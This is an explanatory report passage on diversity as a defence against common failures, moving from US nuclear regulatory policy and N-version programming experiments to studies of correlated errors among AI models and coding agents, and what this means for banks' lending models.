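| Kind | Highest-ranked form | Lower-ranked form |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components |
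| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Function | Different physical mechanisms, such as control rods and boron | Different response times |
| People | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different measurements based on different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux | A second set of similar sensors |
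| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program architecture | Different programming languages |

Two fundamentally different equipment designs from one manufacturer rank as more diverse than the same design from two manufacturers. Preckshot gives the extreme case of two suppliers that buy the same circuit board from a third company and sell it under their own labels. A rule that only counted suppliers would treat these boards as diverse.

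Using different people does not guarantee different mistakes either. Preckshot cites sparse experimental evidence that separate programmers working from the same requirements too often make similar mistakes. He also warns that a company with little nuclear experience may add diversity but make basic errors that a more experienced one would avoid.

The guide gives no formula for combining the six kinds of diversity. A digital system and a non-digital one easily count as diverse. Two digital systems with different computers from different manufacturers also need either some software diversity or some diversity of both function and signal. If one developer supplies both systems on similar equipment, their software must differ, and so must either their functions or their signals. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010)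 proposed strategies for plants that need more diversity. The NRC tells its staff not to rely solely on its diversity scoring method, because nobody has benchmarked that method.

### How a plant shows that it has enough

Under Preckshot's method, an analyst divides the system into blocks, each small enough to understand and separate enough that a fault inside it will not spread. The analyst decides which blocks are effectively identical, assumes that a common failure disables them, and checks whether the rest of the plant can keep the radiation dose within set limits. The dose must not exceed 10 per cent of the regulatory limit for events that operators expect during the plant's life, or the full limit for serious accidents.

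By 1994 engineers had applied this kind of analysis to several new reactors, and manufacturers had changed their designs to deal with some of the weaknesses it revealed.

The current NRC guidance lets an applicant rule out a common failure if the system contains enough diversity. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function on its own. The parts must not share components, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could disable the function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. The operator must check regularly that each part still works.

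An applicant can instead rely on testing, but only a few simple devices can meet the standard. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, and the results must match answers set in advance.

The depth of the analysis depends on what is at stake. The reactor shutdown system needs a rigorous assessment, but the control room cooling system needs a less rigorous one because staff have other ways to manage the temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary.

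### Why the NRC accepted alternatives

Under the 1993 policy, a plant needed a diverse backup whenever a common failure could disable a safety function, even if the added risk was small. This requirement could discourage operators from replacing ageing analog equipment. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues describe software common-cause failure as a remaining obstacle to approving digital technology.

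In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the agency's commissioners to widen the policy. Dorman reported that the existing rules had worked, but argued that digital design and risk assessment methods had matured enough to allow more flexibility. Under the proposal, an applicant could show that other measures were adequate, or that a common-cause failure would add little risk.

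The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. According to *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), a diverse backup is still required if a common-cause failure would add significant risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate. The wider policy also lets an applicant propose an alternative to the separate control-room controls if the plant would be equally safe.

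Dorman conceded that there was still too little experience to estimate the probability of a common digital failure with confidence. An applicant therefore cannot claim that good design has made such a failure in a critical system rare enough to ignore. But it can assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much the failure would add to the risk of an accident. If the added risk is small even under that assumption, the plant may not need a diverse backup.

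The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how many accidents the rule has prevented. It has clearly changed what manufacturers build, while the 10 per cent rule for credit ratings has barely changed which ratings issuers buy. One reason for the difference is that the NRC examines a small number of designs before licensing and can reject them, whereas national authorities would have to check thousands of issuers' notes after the event.

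### Applying the credit-rating rules to AI

A 10 per cent rule for AI would need an official list of developers' market shares. A list based on revenue would miss free open-weight models, as a sales-based HHI does. It would also count a company as small if it resold a lightly modified version of a dominant model. A bank could then comply by adding a near copy of the model it already had. The list would therefore have to trace each product to its base model and measure use rather than sales.

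The rule would also have to be binding, and capable small developers would have to exist. Supervisors and large customers could help by approving more of these developers, since a bank has little reason to buy a model its supervisor does not accept.

Rotation would instead make a bank better prepared to lose a supplier, because a bank that had to change developers every four years would have to keep its data and tests portable. But rotation replaces one model with another without adding a second opinion, and ten banks could rotate through the same few models together.

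### Applying the nuclear rules to AI

Applying the nuclear approach to AI would mean taking a particular use, such as loan screening, and working out what would happen if every copy of the model failed in the same way. Most of the six kinds of diversity have a rough equivalent in AI. For signal diversity, a second system could assess applicants using their bank transactions instead of their credit history. For design diversity, the second system could be a simple scorecard instead of a language model. Either might add more independence than a second language model that uses the same application form, even one from a different developer.

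The ban on shared tools would be harder to meet. For AI models, the closest equivalent to a shared tool is training data, because a flaw in it can enter every model trained on it. An examiner would need to know what data each developer used and whether one model was trained on another's answers, but developers often keep this information secret. Without it, the examiner could only compare how the finished models behave.

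Exhaustive testing is not a realistic alternative. A scorecard with 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible inputs, which a computer can check quickly, but a model that reads free text has far too many to check. The tests also need a correct answer for every input. Engineers can get those answers from a reactor's specification, which defines when it should shut down, but lenders have no such specification for which applicants will repay.

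A regulator would also have to decide which error is worse. In a reactor, either of two diverse systems can trigger a shutdown, which makes a missed emergency less likely but a needless shutdown more likely. Suppose a bank approves a loan if either of two models approves it, and each model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of sound applicants and wrongly approves 10 per cent of unsound ones. In the simple model used earlier, if the correlation is 0.6 for both kinds of error, the bank would refuse only 6.4 per cent of sound applicants but approve 13.6 per cent of unsound ones. With independent errors, the figures would be 1 and 19 per cent. More diversity would help sound applicants but cost the bank more in bad loans, unless it sent disagreements to a loan officer.

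The NRC's pessimistic assumptions may be the easiest part to copy. A bank that does not know how often its two models make the same errors can assume that they always do. If it can tolerate the resulting harm, including to people it wrongly refuses, it does not need to prove that the models differ. Otherwise, it needs another safeguard, such as a limit on loan size or a human review.

The NRC makes this assessment plant by plant, and its policy does not require one plant's safety systems to differ from another's. For AI, a supervisor would have to add up the harm across all the banks that use a model. A loss that one bank can absorb may be dangerous if fifty banks suffer it in the same month. If all the banks wrongly refused the same applicants, that would amount to systemic exclusion.

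## Separately written programs that fail together

Experiments can test the nuclear guide's warning that separate programmers often make similar mistakes, and most of the evidence comes from research on N-version programming. Several people or teams each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the programs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. Computer scientists proposed this method in 1978 as a software equivalent of spare hardware. A diversity requirement for AI rests on the same hope that separate developers will make different mistakes.

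By the mid-1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions two such systems. The Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs that controlled its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways did the same with signalling programs around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the results differed. Some supporters argued that taking a vote among the programs' outputs would allow each program to be less reliable, and even suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. These arguments depended on the programs failing independently, which nobody had rigorously tested.

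### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The program had to check fifteen conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

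Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same fault from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong or if it crashed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Shared teachers do not explain the excess, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

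Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programs checked for only one of these. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

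The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the others, which weakens the objection that the experiment used students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing the study. The original paper concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts. It did not conclude that the method never works, and it acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications.

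### Why independent work produces dependent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion that fail on input *x*. If someone picks two of these programs independently and at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

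P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The term (E[θ])² is the independence baseline. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than the baseline. The same reasoning applies to test questions that are hard for every language model.

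Suppose θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.001 for 90 per cent of inputs and 0.1 for the other 10 per cent. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109. If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or about 0.001, which is 8.4 times as high. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 1.1 per cent to 9.2 per cent.

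The correlation between the two programs' failures is only about 0.08. The formula given earlier puts their effective number at 1.85, close to the 2 for fully independent programs. But when failures are rare, even a small correlation can account for most joint failures. A regulator who wants to prevent joint failures should therefore count them directly instead of relying on the effective number.

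Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a voting system would need. In a hypothetical case they considered realistic, each program failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs on average, and the system had to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would have been enough if they failed independently, but the system needed seventeen because the same inputs tended to be difficult for all of them.

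Adding programs to a majority vote can make a system worse, because voting reduces mistakes that few programs make but increases those that most programs make. On an input that 60 per cent of programs get wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 65 per cent of the time, and a vote of a very large number is almost always wrong.

### What different methods can add

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by different methods, such as with different languages or testing procedures. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, then

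P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. The programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method B has the same failure rates as method A in the example above, but a different 10 per cent of inputs are hard for it. Each program still fails on an average of 10,900 inputs per million, but the number of joint failures changes greatly.

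| Pair of programs | Expected joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 119 |
| Same method, so the same hard inputs | 1,001 |
| Different methods, with no hard inputs in common | 21 |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review this research in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, but they expect different methods to help if they are equally reliable, because the inputs that are hard for each method are unlikely to be exactly the same. If one method is much less reliable, its extra failures can outweigh the benefit of diversity.

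This advantage holds for systems that fail only when every program fails, but it is not guaranteed under majority voting. Suppose one program fails on inputs 1 and 2, another on 2 and 3, and a third on 1 and 3. No two programs fail on the same set of inputs, but each input causes two of the three to fail. The majority is therefore wrong on all three inputs, while each program alone is wrong on only two.

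Keeping teams apart can also restrict the communication that helps software and system engineers find errors in the requirements. Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 for this reason, although Airbus used it on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft.

For AI, the covariance formula is a more exact way to judge a second model than looking at who developed it. The second model is most useful if it does well on the cases where the first is likely to fail. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the formula to AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it for flaws. Ghanem argues that choosing a checker from a different vendor removes only part of what the systems share, because vendors typically train on overlapping public data. Rule-based analysis tools and mathematical proofs could provide more independent checks, but only for the kinds of fault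 they cover.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because writing several programs was expensive. AI coding agents, which can write and correct whole programs, have made it much cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with such agents, using the original specification. The study used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. Each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-input test.

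| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Worst program's share of all failures | 51% | 56% |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' did. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates, so the students' inexperience may explain part of the difference.

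Joint failures were 3.7 times as common as independence predicts, compared with about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio does not mean that the agents were more independent than the students, because one program accounts for about 85 of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. That program, the worst of the 48, failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, independence would predict only about 30 joint failures, but the other programs still failed together on at least 419 inputs, 14 times as many.

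Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs, which was possible only for the 21 programs that failed at least once. Pairs from different agent systems were only slightly less likely to fail on exactly the same inputs (87 of 158, or 55 per cent) than pairs from the same agent system (34 of 52, or 65 per cent). These numbers are possible only if 16 of the 21 programs all failed on exactly the same inputs.

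### The circle error

Most of the faulty programs made mistakes in conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees. In that case, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is bigger.

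The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the triangle's circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this error wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

Ron and colleagues trace most failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions seem hard rather than ambiguous, because programs only have to check whether a circle can contain the points, and the specification never mentions a circumcircle. The angle rules are a better example of ambiguity. Programmers may measure an angle in either direction, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But they must compare numbers to only six significant digits, and in borderline cases the two directions then give different answers. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. Choosing different developers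 cannot protect against a misleading specification, because they all receive the same one.

The experiment used a single specification and ran each combination of agent, model and language only once. The models' training data also overlap, so some may have learned the same mistaken geometry from the same texts. The experiment cannot separate that cause from the difficulty of the problem, which also led people to make mistakes in 1986.

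### How much voting helped

In both experiments, voting helped on average even though failures were correlated. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs in the 1986 experiment were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

In 2026, Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The share that never failed rose from 56 per cent of single programs to 68 per cent of groups.

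Most of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program. The worst program caused over half of all single-program failures, and without it the average would have been 173. Voting among the other 47 programs would then have reduced the average to between 112 and 140, a cut of between a fifth and a third, compared with two thirds when the worst program is included.

Voting could not remove 419 shared failures. When two programs in a group had the same circle error, which was the most common mistake, they outvoted the third even if it was right. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting did limit the number of failures.

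Ordinary testing has the same weakness. A second set of 200 random tests would have had an 88 per cent chance of exposing the worst program, but only an 8 per cent chance of exposing an error that affects 419 inputs in a million. Raising the second chance to 99 per cent would take about 11,000 tests. The common test suggested earlier for banks' models, with a few hundred cases, could measure how far frequent errors overlap, but it would probably miss a rare error that all the models share.

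For this task, the best choice was to use programs from a single agent system, OpenAI Codex. None of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any of the million inputs, so a group of three would have made no errors on them. But a buyer would not have known this from the 200 acceptance tests, because all 48 programs had passed them.

Coding agents could also create a monoculture that is hard to detect. Suppose ten banks each ask an agent to write a program that applies the same lending rule. The finished programs may contain no AI, so a list of the models each bank runs would not reveal the connection. Yet the programs could all make the same errors on unusual applicants if the agents misinterpreted the rule in the same way.

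### Mixed models and single models

The missile program is only one problem. In July 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, covered 224 problems from programming contests, excluding those too easy or too hard to reveal differences. Twelve language models each wrote 75 programs per problem, in five programming languages and in response to three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41 per cent, and ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

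The remaining programs often failed on the same tests. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed numbers, 72 per cent did.

The researchers counted a program or a voting group as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five.

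They also calculated how much of the possible gain voting achieved. Suppose single programs average 0.88 and voting would reach 0.95 if their failures were independent. A group that reaches 0.91 has gained 0.03 out of a possible 0.07, or 43 per cent. The table shows this share for groups of five.

| What the five programs might share | Share of the possible gain if all five share it | Share if they differ |
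|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of instruction | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped much more than changing the language or the instructions, but mixed groups still achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

Despite this result, groups of five from a single model had a higher absolute reliability (0.94) than groups of mixed models (0.91). This is because strong models dominate the single-model average, while mixed groups more often include programs from weak models. Discarding programs that failed the basic tests left strong models with more programs, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of programs. If a strong model has 60 programs left on a problem and a weak one has 30, the strong model can form 38 times as many groups of five.

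The 0.94 figure mainly reflects how good those strong models are, and it does not show that copies of one model make better partners. Nogueira and colleagues judge diversity by the share of the possible gain, which accounts for how reliable each program is on its own. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more from programs by other models than from more of their own.

The results depended heavily on which models were paired. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and groups of five drawn from them realised 69 per cent of the possible gain. Groups of five drawn from two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, were less reliable than their average member. Either pair would satisfy a rule that only required a second model.

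No combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 by itself, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Both models come from OpenAI. Every bank that wanted the most reliable program would therefore have chosen GPT-OSS alone.

The twelve models did not include the largest leading systems, so these figures may not apply to the best current models. In this experiment, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, but each still tended to repeat its own mistakes.

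Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. In one problem, a program had to work out which values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 faulty programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of examining how the values were arranged. Yet the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. A supervisor who compared only test results could therefore conclude that two models had different weaknesses when the same weakness had made them fail on different cases.

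## Wrong answers shared by models from different developers

Coding experiments have compared at most a few dozen models on narrow tasks. Multiple-choice tests allow much larger comparisons, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models answered the same questions. These records also show whether two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer. Anyone who uses one model to check another could mistake a shared error for confirmation.

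### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used answers from two leaderboards. One, from Stanford University, covers subjects such as law and astronomy, with four options per question. The other, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses harder questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. A four-option question has three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time.

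| | Stanford | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random choice | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random choice predicts | 97.5% | 100% |

Suppose a bank asks two models 1,000 four-option questions about its loan files and accepts any answer on which they agree. If both models are wrong on 100 questions and give the same answer on 60 per cent of those, the bank accepts 60 wrong answers. If the models chose among the wrong options at random, it would accept about 33.

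These percentages do not show how often both models are wrong. That rate is what matters when a model can only approve or refuse a loan, because two models that are wrong about the same application always give the same answer.

Two models on the Stanford leaderboard, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the US company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions and chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A rule that counted suppliers would treat them as separate, but a bank that used one to check the other would catch almost none of the mistakes they both made.

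### What a second developer changes

Kim and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair affects agreement when the other features stay the same. For the Stanford leaderboard, the equation is

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022*S* + 0.055*a*₁ + 0.054*a*₂ + 0.026*a*₁*a*₂

Here *S* is 1 if the two models share a developer and 0 if they do not. The terms *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the models' accuracies, measured in standard deviations above the average. The equation gives these predictions:

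| Pair of models | Predicted agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different developers | 60% |
| Average accuracy, same developer | 62% |
| Both one standard deviation below average, different developers | 52% |
| Both one standard deviation above average, different developers | 74% |

On this leaderboard, accuracy mattered far more than whether two models had the same developer. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of shared wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture (the basic design of a model) added another 7.6. Raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5 points.

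A rule that requires a second developer changes *S* from 1 to 0. For two Stanford models of average accuracy, this lowers the predicted agreement from 62 to 60 per cent, which is still 27 points above random choice. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, changing both the developer and the architecture lowers the predicted agreement from about 54 to 40 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Requiring a different architecture as well as a different developer would therefore reduce agreement about twice as much as requiring only a different developer, but most of the agreement would remain.

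Buyers also tend to want the most accurate models, which agree most on their mistakes. This may be because accurate models rarely fail on easy questions, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some answers counted as mistakes may also be correct, because the answer key is wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong answers as equally wrong.

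The regression explains 61 per cent of the variation between pairs on the Stanford leaderboard and 34 per cent on Hugging Face's. Pairs with similar features can therefore behave quite differently, so a buyer could learn more by testing two models together than by checking who made them.

### Three developers' forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A model's error is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74.

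The average correlation (*r*) between the three models is 0.77, so the formula for the effective number of independent models gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.18. The paper's figure of about 1.3 is 1/*r*, the upper limit for an unlimited number of such models.

Much of this correlation could come from how the paper defines an error. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen, and their forecasts vary independently around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and the variance of each forecaster's guesses is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The errors are correlated because both include the same unpredictable outcome. An effective number near 1 correctly indicates that averaging the forecasts would help little, but it does not show that the forecasters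 share a bias.

The paper's better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Some of their errors were probably avoidable, since the Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. However, the human forecasters could follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background.

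### Changing the model and changing the developer

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) separated the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a different developer. In their main experiment, two AI agents worked one after the other on 18,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, and a fixed program scored each agent's work. The first agent always used Mistral Small, from the French developer Mistral. The second used Mistral Small for 6,000 tasks, a smaller Mistral model called Ministral for another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 for the rest.

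The odds ratio in the table is the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails, divided by its odds of failing when the first succeeds. The ratio would be 1 if the agents failed independently.

| Second agent's model | Both agents failed | Expected if independent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 36.3% | 14.6% | about 780 |
| Ministral (same developer) | 38.2% | 19.9% | about 130 |
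| Gemma 3 (different developer) | 33.1% | 14.0% | about 107 |

Using a different model greatly weakened the link between the agents' failures. Choosing one from another developer made no clear further difference, because the gap between 130 and 107 could be due to chance. In all three cases, some of the link may have arisen because the second agent received the first one's faulty work. But the researchers also tried two arrangements in which the agents could not see each other's work, and there too, changing the model weakened the link, while changing the developer had no consistent effect.

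The experiment used only one substitute from the same developer and one from another, both small models. Ministral failed 51 per cent of the tasks, against 37 per cent for the other two, so the experiment changed the model's skill as well as its identity. The researchers chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the results, although they also report the measure they had registered in advance. They warn that the experiment cannot support a general purchasing policy on developer diversity.

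### How grading affects the result

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Zhipu. The models had to answer 41 questions by searching a folder of invented financial documents, most of them irrelevant to any given question.

| | Original grading | Revised grading |
|---|---|---|
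| Average correlation between two models' results | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Share of missed questions that at least four of the six models missed | 47% | 14% |
| Effective number of independent models, by the formula | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The original automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". This fault can create a false correlation, because every model that uses the abbreviation appears to make the same mistake. The revised grading is provisional, and 41 questions are too few for a precise estimate. Sánchez concludes only that the models' results were positively correlated, and does not estimate how well a panel of them would work, because the study set no independence baseline.

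A supervisor comparing banks' models would face the same problem. Grading the answers with another AI model could introduce a different fault. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because mistakes the two models shared counted as correct. People would therefore need to check at least a sample of the grades.

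### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Even with perfect grading, researchers have to decide how much agreement to expect from independent models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that no single baseline is correct, and that whether researchers find a monoculture can depend on which one they choose. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and Kim and colleagues' study, and the paper reanalyses data from the two leaderboards used in that study.

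The main problem is that some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee's theory implies that two models will therefore get the same question wrong more often than their overall accuracy predicts, even if they have nothing else in common.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that designers of school and psychological tests use to separate a person's ability from a question's difficulty. The probability that model *j* is right on item *i* is

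P(right) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how much ability matters for that item. The function Φ converts the result into the probability of a right answer. The researchers estimated the abilities and item values from the data, then subtracted each predicted probability from the actual score, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They measured the correlation between these differences for each pair of models. A positive correlation means that the two models agree more than expected from their abilities and the items' difficulty.

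The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item. A model gets an item right by choosing the option if it is correct or avoiding it if it is wrong. A tempting wrong option is therefore a hard item, and the baseline predicts that many models will choose it.

In the first experiment, the researchers initially set the difficulty of every item, *d*ᵢ, to zero, so that only ability and *a*ᵢ could explain the results. They found strong positive correlations, as earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank sharply on both leaderboards, and some became slightly negative. On the Stanford data, difficulty seemed to explain nearly all the agreement.

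This objection weakens the claim that 60 per cent agreement is far more than independent models would show. It may also weaken the finding that accurate models agree more, if their mistakes are concentrated on questions with tempting wrong answers. It applies less to Kim and colleagues' comparison of developers, since same-developer and different-developer pairs answered the same questions. If difficulty explains most of the agreement, it would also help explain why changing the developer made so little difference.

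But Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some flexible enough baseline makes the models look independent. If ten models are identical, for example, a baseline could sort the questions into those every model gets right and those every model gets wrong. Results do not vary within either group, so no correlation remains, and the models would show no excess agreement relative to this baseline.

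### How a uniform group can hide its uniformity

The second experiment kept the baseline that accounts for question difficulty but changed the set of models analysed. The researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the baseline counts the models' shared failures as expected.

To test this, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and were likely to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, they found almost no excess correlation. They then added 2 logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and, finally, 25 artificial models whose chance of being right was the same on every case. The correlation among the forests became visible as these models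 were added, because the other models were often right on cases that the forests tended to get wrong.

The same thing happened with real language models. OpenAI's models on the Stanford leaderboard showed little excess correlation when the researchers analysed them alone, but much more when the analysis included other developers' models.

The Stanford results could therefore mean that the models are nearly independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or that they are all so alike that their shared mistakes make questions look hard. Jo and colleagues could not tell which is right. The Hugging Face data were clearer. Those models formed two clusters that matched their contributors and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, and the researchers concluded that this group contains some monoculture.

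### Joint failure or excess over a baseline

A creditworthy applicant refused by two banks is harmed whether the banks' models share a flaw or the case was hard. To measure harm, a regulator should therefore count joint failures, which requires no baseline. A rule that rewarded low correlation could favour a pair of models that fails jointly more often, as it would have in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment. Ministral's failures were less correlated with the first agent's than those of a second copy of Mistral Small were. But because Ministral was a weaker model, both agents failed on the same task more often with Ministral (38.2 per cent of tasks) than with the second copy (36.3 per cent).

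A baseline can help the regulator choose a remedy by showing how many joint failures a different model might prevent. Suppose two banks' models each wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 sound applicants, and both refuse the same 50. If their errors were independent, they would have only 10 wrong refusals in common. The regulator tests other equally accurate models to see how many sound applicants both models in a typical pair refuse.

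| Sound applicants per 1,000 refused by both models | If other pairs do no better | If other pairs do better |
|---|---|---|
| The banks' current models | 50 | 50 |
| A typical pair of alternative models | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants whom a change of model would probably help | 0 | 30 |

If other pairs do better, a diversity requirement could prevent up to 30 of the 50 joint refusals. If not, requiring a second developer would probably help nobody, and the applicants need a human review or a system that uses different information. The most useful baseline for this decision is the performance of the available alternatives, which may be far from completely independent.

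The uniform-group problem applies here too. If all the alternatives are similar language models, a result of 50 shows only that the same applicants are hard for such models. The regulator should therefore also test loan officers and simple scorecards on the same cases. If their results are correct for many of the 50 applicants, requiring a different kind of system could help even though requiring another developer would not.

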